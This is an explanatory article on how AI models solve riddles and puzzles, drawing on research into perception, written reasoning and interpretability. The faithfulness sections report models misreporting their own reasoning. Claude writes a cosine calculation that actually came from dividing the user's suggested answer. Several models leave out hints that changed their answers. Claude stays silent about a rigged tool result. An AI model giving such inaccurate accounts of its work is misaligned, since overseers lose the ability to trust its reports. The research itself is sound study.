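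GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro generally recognised the real illusions, but they also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they described nearly all of the altered pictures that way. Models make the same mistake on famous riddles with the trick removed.

Ullman suspects that the models were matching each picture to similar ones from their training, which would be a visual form of retrieval. He also included much simpler control pictures, such as two plain blocks with a question about which was brighter, to check that the models could judge brightness or length. The three models sometimes called these illusions too. Since the controls barely resembled any famous picture, the models may also have been responding to the question, which is of a kind people usually ask about illusions.

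The experiment doesn't show where the mistake happened. The image encoder might have encoded the long and short lines too similarly for the language model to distinguish them. Or the language model might have received the correct lengths but given a familiar explanation instead of using them. Either mistake would produce the same answer, that the lines only appear to differ.

These were models from 2024, but the problem persists. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of the wrong answers to their easy questions, models had answered the well-known version of the question or accepted a false assumption in it. That figure covers text as well as pictures.

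### Why more reasoning doesn't fix a misread picture

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* tests most of the leading models. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, and a second model attributed almost the same share. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 58% of the questions included pictures, so pictures accounted for a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

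They then varied how much the models reasoned, counting a question as solved only if a model repeatedly answered every version of it correctly. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

The car park puzzles showed the same pattern, and the usual design of these models may explain why. The encoder processes the picture only once, so while the model reasons in writing, it can consult the visual tokens again but can't change them. If the tokens don't clearly show whether a ring holds six keys or seven, the model can't find out by reasoning longer.

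Rebuses seem to be different. In Lee and colleagues' study, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini solved about twice as many as GPT-4o did. The models differ in other ways too, but the gap is what we would expect if much of the difficulty came after the seeing stage. Image encoders also did no better on these rebuses at higher resolution. Large printed words are easy to see, and the solver's problem is to work out what their arrangement means.

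Even so, we can't assume that a model sees a picture accurately. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 21 visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11. But no model scored above 45% on reading text in pictures, and every model failed on 62% of the counting questions. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% by the strict measure. The results depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people find easy and that at least one earlier model had failed.

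People and models also have difficulty with different kinds of questions. When people answered Kelly and colleagues' candidate questions, they were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). Models were least accurate on the visual questions (83%) and most accurate on the mathematical and symbolic ones (98%). A rebus may therefore be hard for a person because of its wordplay but hard for a model because of its drawing.

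Perceiving a picture includes noticing which part of it matters. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that people answer by visual intuition. It attributed 53% to perception and 41% to failures to infer something the picture doesn't show directly, such as a hidden quantity or a person's intention. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which in a rebus could be the gap where the 1 should be.

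### Where position gets lost inside the model

Researchers can look inside open models to find out how far a visual detail gets through the model. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used 768 simple scatter plots, each with one to 16 coloured shapes on a grid, and asked questions such as where the red square was. Like the puzzle that puts "head" above "heels", these questions depend on position, but answering them doesn't require recognising a phrase or wordplay.

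The three models in the study pass pictures to the language layers in two ways. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 follow the usual design, which puts visual tokens in the prompt. Llama 3.2 keeps the picture separate and adds special layers in which the text positions attend to the picture.

The researchers trained probes to read each shape's coordinates from the activations. In the image encoders of all three models, the probes were right 100% of the time. In the language layers, the results differed:

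- In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered.
- In Llama 3.2, it rose after the first layer that consults the picture but stayed below the encoder's level.
- In InternVL3, it remained fairly high.

The models' answers followed a similar pattern. InternVL3 listed the coordinates almost perfectly even on crowded plots, while the other two models fell to about 20%. So in those two, the encoder kept the position information, but the language model lost it early in its processing. Tartaglini and colleagues locate the main problem in this hand-off.

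Their probes were linear, so they could have missed positions that the language layers stored in a more complex form. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers wrote the correct coordinates into the prompt, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic questions, which shows that they could use the positions when given them as text.

Giving the models the correct coordinates made all three perform worse on plots with up to 128 points, where they had to judge an overall pattern such as a correlation or a cluster. A list of numbers is a good substitute for a picture when the answer depends on a few positions, as in "head over heels", but it may be a poor one when the solver has to recognise a shape made of many parts.

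*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) also found that the image encoder of a newer model, Qwen3-VL 8B, preserves detail. Probes could read every tested feature of a set of flowcharts from the encoder.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, followed the picture further through the language layers of three models, including LLaVA-OneVision. They tested how well objects could be separated from their background using the values at the visual tokens (the contents that attention passes on). The separation improved over the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply, probably because the last layers mainly produce text. So LLaVA-OneVision's language layers refine some visual information, such as the outlines of objects, even though exact positions become harder to read there.

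The language model doesn't always use this information in its answer. In one test, it answered a third of the questions about artistic style without using the correct information present inside it.

The order of the prompt also matters. When the picture comes before the question, the visual tokens can't attend to the question. Liu and colleagues found that putting relevant text before the picture made the visual tokens more useful on all three tasks they tried. A model that reads "this is a rebus, and the position of the words matters" before the picture might therefore process "head" and "heels" differently from one that reads it afterwards.

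These internal studies used plots, flowcharts and photographs, and the models were much smaller than GPT-6 or Gemini 4. If their results carry over to rebuses, a model's encoder could represent the positions of "head" and "heels", but the positions could be lost before the search for a phrase begins. The model would then answer "head and heels", as would a model that kept the positions but didn't use them as a clue.

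## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was found?

When a model reasons in writing before it answers the cowboy riddle, it might produce something like this (an invented example):

> He arrives on Friday and stays three days, so he should leave on Monday, but he leaves on Friday. Maybe he crosses a time zone? No, that changes the date by a day at most. Maybe "Friday" is a name instead of a day. He rides into town, so it could be his horse's name. Then he rides in and out on Friday, and the three days can be any three days, so that works.

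The written guesses could be a real search. The model can compare each guess with the clues on later passes, and because rejected guesses stay in the text, it can avoid repeating them. Unlike a single forward pass, a written search can continue until the model runs out of tokens, as Gemini 4 Argon did on some of the championship crosswords.

But even if every line of the example is accurate, it doesn't explain why the model guessed that "Friday" was a name. After "Maybe", it could have continued in thousands of ways, yet it wrote "'Friday' isn't a day here" within a few forward passes. It may have retrieved the idea from other riddles in which a name looks like an ordinary word. Or both readings of "Friday" may have been active from the start, with the name reading becoming dominant once the model had written down the contradiction. In a conventional search program, anyone can read the code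 that produces the candidates, but here the network produces them, so the written search doesn't explain the hardest part of solving the riddle.

### Insight or brute force?

Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, examined the kind of solutions that models write. They took 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from among those that users of the puzzle website Braingle had rated hardest. They then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each solution worked through the possibilities until one fitted (brute force) or found an idea that made this unnecessary.

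In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The clues imply that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. With no special instructions, o3 worked out the ratio. The researchers report that it then checked every possible amount. When they told it to avoid brute force, it wrote the digit move as an equation and needed only a few calculations. Both methods give $538,461 for Sue and $384,615 for Sandy.

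The table shows how often four of the seven models used brute force. The second prompt asked for rigorous reasoning, discouraged guessing and included a hint.

| Model | Maths, plain prompt | Maths, second prompt | Logic, plain prompt | Logic, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 7% | 18% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 17% | 21% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 36% | 39% | 32% |

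The human solutions on the website used brute force for about 13% of the maths problems and 10% of the logic problems. o3's rate in maths was close to the human rate, but it often used brute force on different problems. With the plain prompt, only o3 used brute force on 9.5% of the maths problems, only the human solution did on 7.5%, and both did on 3.5%.

These figures describe the solutions as the models presented them. OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw reasoning, so a neat argument could be the write-up of a long trial-and-error search. The judge was also grading its own solutions.

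Brute force is also poorly suited to riddles, because nobody can list every way to reinterpret a sentence. The problems in the collection most like riddles depend on spotting a pattern. One describes a five-letter word whose letters can be multiplied and divided, and the solver has to think of Roman numerals (the answer is "civil"). Models did worst on this category in both sets, although people had rated it about as hard as the rest.

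### Do changes of mind improve the answer?

The solution in the cowboy example depends on a change of mind. DeepSeek became known for a model that wrote "Wait" partway through a problem and then changed its approach, which many people took as a sign of insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such changes lead to better answers.

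The researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its more successful attempts. The main model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, was trained on cryptic clues, maths problems and a grid version of the Rush Hour car puzzle. They tested it at 20 points during training, with eight attempts per problem at each of four levels of randomness. They then used GPT-4o to mark any clear change of strategy in the reasoning.

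Across all the models and tasks, 6.3% of the attempts included a change. For the main model, 2.6% of the attempts with a change were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one. That looks terrible for changes of mind, but the model almost never solved Rush Hour, and Rush Hour supplied about five in six of the attempts with a change. The separate results are more informative:

| Task | Attempts with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
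|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Cryptic clues are the task most like a riddle, since the solver usually has to give up the obvious reading. The model was right twice as often in attempts where it changed its approach, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.26). The test had only 130 clues, and at the highest level of randomness, attempts with a change did worse.

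In maths, attempts with changes were less accurate than attempts without them, even on the same problem. This doesn't prove that the changes lowered accuracy, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly.

The researchers also ran every problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. Maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Accuracy on cryptic clues rose by less than half a percentage point, because the second run corrected 5,380 wrong answers but replaced 5,004 correct ones with wrong ones. Telling a model to reconsider may not help much if it can't find the right reading of a clue.

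These findings come from a model that solved about one clue in ten, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which completed the championship crosswords without an error. The method also relied on explicit signs such as "wait", so it would miss a change of interpretation that the written reasoning didn't mark.

Larger models also seldom change an answer once they have written it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a complete answer, using five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

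So a long stretch of checking is often not a search, but the model may have searched before it reached its first answer. If it gave up on two methods before it had a number, Kang and colleagues would still count that number as its first answer. On harder problems the first answer came later, as we would expect if the models searched more beforehand.

### An explanation that doesn't match the computation

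When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, its explanation didn't match the computation they found inside the model. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that its last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

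"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, while training shaped its own way of adding without anyone describing it. Explanations of the cowboy riddle are common online, so a model could likewise repeat one after finding the answer some other way.

In that example the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped to produce it. Reasoning that comes first can mislead too. In another test, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included the user's own answer, 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The features inside the model showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's written calculation changed to match. When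 the problem needed only the square root of 64, which Claude could work out, it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In larger tests of this kind, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

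In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

How often models acknowledge the hints depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's rate at 74.8%. Even within that study, the models' overall rate was 69.7% by one automatic method and 82.6% by another.

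What researchers find also depends on which text they read. Many reasoning models write a long stretch of reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had misled one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning and the answer differed on whether the model had used the hint. One of the largest gaps was in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. According to *Lie to Me*, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. So the explanation that comes with a riddle's answer may be much less informative than the reasoning before it.

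Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be incomplete without being false, since nobody writes down everything that influenced them. In some of its settings, letting the models write more raised the share that mentioned the hint to up to 90%.

For puzzles, though, an omission can matter a lot. If a model recognises the cowboy riddle from its training text but writes out a search that ends at the horse, the reader will get the wrong idea of how it found the answer, even if every sentence is true.

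### When the model has to write its working

These hints were easy to use, because a model can take in "the answer is A" in a single forward pass without writing anything about it. The reply to the hint experiments is that a hard problem can take more steps in sequence than one pass allows, and then some of the intermediate results have to go through the text.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this with harder clues. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, chose maths questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were hard to use. For one, the model had to solve a brainteaser in an email about a donkey eating pasta, then add 4 to the answer.

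METR looked at 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't work out without writing out their reasoning. The reasoning plausibly left out both the clue and the main steps of solving it in only three attempts, and even those may have been labelling errors. When the clues were easy, the models often didn't mention them.

This is good evidence that the text contains the main steps when the model needs them to reach the answer. But METR used an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, and it counted reasoning as faithful if the steps were there, even when the model gave a false account of where they came from. In an invented example from the report, a model claims that it saw the sum in a dream. This lenient standard is the more useful one for studying the algorithm, because the steps matter more than whether the model credits the clue.

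It is hard to know which problems a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning. Dhoot ran a similar test on 11 models in 2026 and found that this varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, while most of the others needed to write out the steps. Nearly every model could solve simple deduction puzzles immediately, but two models needed written reasoning. Since the newest models can do much more without writing, the set of puzzles that require written reasoning is probably shrinking.

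A strong model may well solve the cowboy riddle in one pass, in which case its written reasoning could contribute little to the answer. GPT-5 did much better on the letter-shape puzzles with more reasoning, so the written text is more likely to help produce the answer there.

### Cutting the reasoning short

One way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to stop it partway and make it answer. If the model outputs "horse" after the first line of the cowboy example, it didn't need the rest.

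*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a score. Let p_k be the probability of the final answer when the model has only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability when it has all T of them. The score is

(1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cutting point, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are. A score of zero means that the answer was just as likely at every cut, so the model could have got it from the question alone.

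In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points in their reasoning and forced them to answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations, and used another model to classify whether the text so far had settled on an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

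On a general-knowledge question about what people meant by "New World Order", a probe already predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence when the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. But on a question about the programming language Python, R1 leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version, then identified the difference and switched. The probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

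Changes of mind appeared in the text about twice as often when the probe's confidence in the answer was lower (4.5% of steps, compared with 2.0%), so they probably reflect real uncertainty more often than not. But Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish whether the written change or the change in the activations came first. The written change tended to come later in some tests and earlier in others, and the results varied with the settings they chose.

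Cutting the text is a flawed test because it removes information as well as reasoning. If a model writes "Friday could be his horse" and researchers delete that line, the answer may change simply because the idea is gone. *CRoS* (2026) shows that this can distort the score. When researchers rewarded models for answers that changed after a cut, the models learned to write less useful reasoning, and no more than 30% of it explicitly led to the final answer.

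A fairer comparison replaces the removed part of the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for models that decide whether to step in or stay silent, and finds that the reasoning's content had a measurable but modest effect. Researchers can also remove a single sentence and have the model regenerate a later one, as in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). If the later sentence comes out the same, it probably didn't depend on the removed one.

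### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item, such as Einstein for the scientists, appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. The item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason.

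When asked why Einstein was missing, the models mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a mix of fields. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the three models gave it as the reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases. So the written reasoning strongly affected the answer, but the models' later explanations were almost useless for finding out what had caused it.

However, an inserted order shows only that models act on text they treat as their own reasoning, not that the sentences they normally write affect their answers. For the cowboy riddle, a better test would change one step of the search, for example by replacing "it could be his horse" with "it could be his hotel". A model that relies on the text should then answer "hotel", or correct the line because a hotel can't be ridden. If it answers "horse" without commenting on the hotel, it probably had the answer before it wrote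 the search.

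## Why have interpretability tools not identified the algorithm?

Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside AI models, have identified the algorithm in at least one case. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) shows how models keep track of a set of objects while someone shuffles them.

### A task where the tools worked

Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and someone makes four swaps:

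1. Swap the first two cups, which gives BAC.
2. Swap the last two, which gives BCA.
3. Swap the first and the last, which gives ACB.
4. Swap the first two, which gives CAB.

The obvious method is to update the order after each swap. The associative algorithm instead combines the swaps themselves. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the first cup to the end, and so do swaps 3 and 4. Doing that twice turns ABC into CAB. The associative algorithm suits a transformer because one layer can combine many pairs of swaps at once, and the next layer can combine the results. It handles sixteen swaps in four layers rather than the sixteen that the obvious method would need.

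In the parity-associative algorithm, the model first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders of three cups. An even number of swaps can only leave the cups as ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number can only leave them as ACB, BAC or CBA. The model then uses an associative calculation to choose among the remaining three.

Li and colleagues also considered the obvious method and a fully parallel one, which takes the same number of layers however long the sequence is. For each algorithm, they worked out what probes should find at each layer of a model that used it. One probe reads the order of the objects after each move, and another reads only whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even.

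| Algorithm | Moves after which a probe can read the order | Reading odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | One more with each layer | No faster than the order |
| Fully parallel | All of them, after a fixed number of layers | Also after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as many with each layer | No faster than the order |
| Parity-associative | Twice as many with each layer | After a fixed number of layers |

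In a sequence of 16 moves, for example, the order probe should succeed after three layers at three positions if the model takes one move at a time, and at eight if it uses the associative algorithm.

The researchers also intervened on the model by changing the first move so that it gave a different final order. They then copied in activations from the original run to see how much they had to restore to get the original answer back. Each algorithm again predicts a different pattern. Under the associative one, the stretch of text they have to restore should grow exponentially with each layer.

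Models of various sizes and designs consistently learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the other two. The models' errors, their attention patterns and the course of their training also supported this conclusion. Chance largely determined which of the two a model learned, although an extra training task could steer it towards one or the other.

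This was possible because every sequence of shuffles has one correct final order and one correct order after each move, so the researchers could label as many training examples for their probes as they wanted. Riddles have none of these advantages. Nobody knows what a model's activations should contain halfway through the cowboy riddle, so nobody can label them.

Shuffles are also easy to change in a controlled way, because replacing one move gives another valid problem with the same steps. But if one "Friday" in the cowboy riddle is changed to "Monday", the trick is gone, and the model may no longer be doing the same task.

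Earlier theoretical work had suggested most of the candidate algorithms, and Li and colleagues could write each one in a few lines of code. The explanations for riddles are much less precise. "Retrieval" covers at least three processes, and none specifies what a model should have computed by layer 10.

As a result, different explanations of how models solve riddles often predict the same observation. For example, parallel weighing predicts that researchers would find both "horse" and "weekday" in the middle layers of a model reading the cowboy riddle. But a model that had memorised the riddle might also show both, because "weekday" is the usual meaning of "Friday" and "horse" is the stored answer.

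Li and colleagues also trained or fine-tuned their models specifically to track shuffles. A general-purpose assistant uses the same weights for many other tasks, so even its method for tracking cups may be harder to find.

### Tracing one answer at a time

For riddles, researchers have no short list of candidate procedures to test, so they have to start from the model's activations and look for a procedure there. The best-known method for this is the attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues used in the Dallas and rabbit experiments.

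1. They train the readable model whose features include "Texas" and "rabbit", as a replacement for the feed-forward layers. It has far more units than they do, but only a few are active at a time, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.
2. They run one prompt through the original model and record its attention weights. They then run the replacement on the same prompt with these weights held fixed. Where the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an error term, so that the totals match.
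3. With the attention weights fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the score of the answer.
4. They remove the weakest links, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting diagram by changing activations in the original model.

The graph leaves out how the model chose its attention weights, because the researchers copied those from the original run. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. This could be a serious gap for riddles. A graph of the cowboy riddle might show that the end of the question received information about horses from the word "rides". But the model might have solved the riddle by attending to "rides" instead of "three days", and the graph wouldn't explain why it did that.

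Inactive features are missing too, so if the model solved the riddle by suppressing the weekday reading, the suppressed feature might not appear. Researchers can't interpret the error terms, which contain whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. The replacement may also reach the same output as the original model through a different computation, which is why step 4 matters.

Lindsey and colleagues discuss these limits. They found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of their prompts, and even those graphs each cover only one prompt. To find a procedure for riddles, researchers would have to compare many graphs and work out what they have in common.

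### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs are hard to read even when they work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English.

The tool consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers first give both some practice on summaries of ordinary text, then train them together to make the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

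FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A score of 0 means a tool does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The tools scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

The researchers tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, using the couplet about the carrot. At the line break, before Claude had written the second line, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. When they made the change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description reflected something that affects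 what Claude writes. But the change worked only about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One referred to an introductory line about a short, sweet verse, but the prompt had no such line. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions of other texts, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more reliable.

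Researchers therefore use the interpretability tool to get ideas, which they test in other ways. In one case, Claude used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The interpretability tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the calculation tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

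Even with a perfectly accurate description of an activation, we would not know the procedure that produced it. Suppose the tool's description at the last word of the cowboy riddle was "a trick question in which Friday is a horse". We would know that the model had found the answer by then, but not how. Similarly, someone who opens Marr's cash register halfway through a bill and reads the running total can't tell whether it adds in columns or counts pennies.

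Describing the model's state at every word would at least show the order in which ideas appear. But "horse" could appear late because the model had just recalled the riddle, because the horse reading had just become stronger than the weekday reading, or because the model had just finished an intermediate step. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what turned one state into the next.

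The verbalizer could also solve the riddle itself from an activation that contains only the clues, since it started as a copy of the model. Training should discourage this, because a description scores well only if it helps rebuild the activation. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training.

### More readable parts

In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, another tool for reading activations. The original averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some of those measurements are very noisy. The new version sorts activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate results that models use in their reasoning.

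Researchers may not always need a replacement model either. Most believe that individual neurons (the units of the feed-forward layers) mix unrelated ideas, which is why they train more readable features. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this belief came from misread early evidence and weak tools. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates from preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

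Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* provides some independent support. In that study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to change models' behaviour. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they changed behaviour about as well as trained methods.

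If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the original network and avoid the errors of a replacement network. They would still have to find out how thousands of readable neurons produce "cheese" from "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

### Several explanations can pass the same test

If researchers produced a diagram of how a model solves the cheese puzzle and it passed every test, a different diagram might also pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem, called identifiability, in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

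Their main example is a logical operation called exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same result, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses. We have to look at its intermediate results. But those are numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers mean "yes". In an invented example, a network has two neurons, P and Q, between its inputs and its output.

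| A | B | P = 2A + B | Q = A + 2B | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Three readings of P and Q fit every row of the table. If we count P as "yes" from 1 upwards and Q as "yes" from 3 upwards, then P means "A or B" and Q means "A and B". The output is 1 when P is "yes" and Q is "no", which is the first formula. If we swap the two thresholds, P means "A and B" and Q means "A or B". If we set both thresholds at 2, P is a copy of A and Q is a copy of B, so the network has not yet computed any part of the answer.

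Interventions should help distinguish these readings, because they imply different results when only Q is changed. Méloux and colleagues also used interventions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tried every way of matching the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons. A match counted as perfect only if swapping in activations from other inputs always produced the output the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

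The researchers also searched starting from the network, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one.

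These totals exaggerate the problem for anyone who wants to know the algorithm. The 159 matches involve only two algorithms, so most differ only in where the steps take place. If every match had the same steps, we would know how the network computes XOR, though not exactly where. But two different algorithms passed the intervention test, which is more worrying.

The networks were also tiny, and language models may be different. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to four. A language model learns far more tasks, which may leave fewer rival explanations. The researchers accept that their results may not hold for large models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

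There is already some evidence that language models don't have a single circuit for each task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found several circuits for the same task. Each was small, reproduced the model's behaviour and seemed complete, but the circuits shared very few parts. One standard task is to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. For this task they found a circuit with only three connections, and even those were not indispensable. They still think such circuits are real and affect the answer. But they think a model has a range of equivalent mechanisms that compete, so researchers shouldn't present any one circuit as the explanation.

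This result is evidence that a task has no single location in the model, but it is weaker evidence that the task has no single algorithm, because different circuits may carry out the same steps.

### Too many circuits to check

Nobody can search a large model as thoroughly as Méloux and colleagues searched theirs, because a model with just 1,000 attention heads has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of heads, a number with 302 digits. Méloux and colleagues also cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on how hard it is for a computer to find circuits, and suggest that this difficulty may fundamentally limit what researchers can learn. Such results usually concern the hardest possible cases, though, and circuits in trained models may be easier to find.

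In practice, researchers use shortcuts, such as scoring each component separately. Separate scoring can miss components that do the same job. If two attention heads both bring "horse" to the end of the riddle, removing just one may change nothing, and a researcher could conclude that neither matters.

Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI. Probes, trained features and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Méloux,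 Dirupo and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as Li and colleagues did with the shuffles.

### Research groups are changing their goals

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had been disappointed by the progress of such ambitious work, its own and other people's. It now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on them. Nanda and colleagues also say that most existing techniques struggle with large models and long written reasoning. The best puzzle solvers are large models that reason at length in writing.

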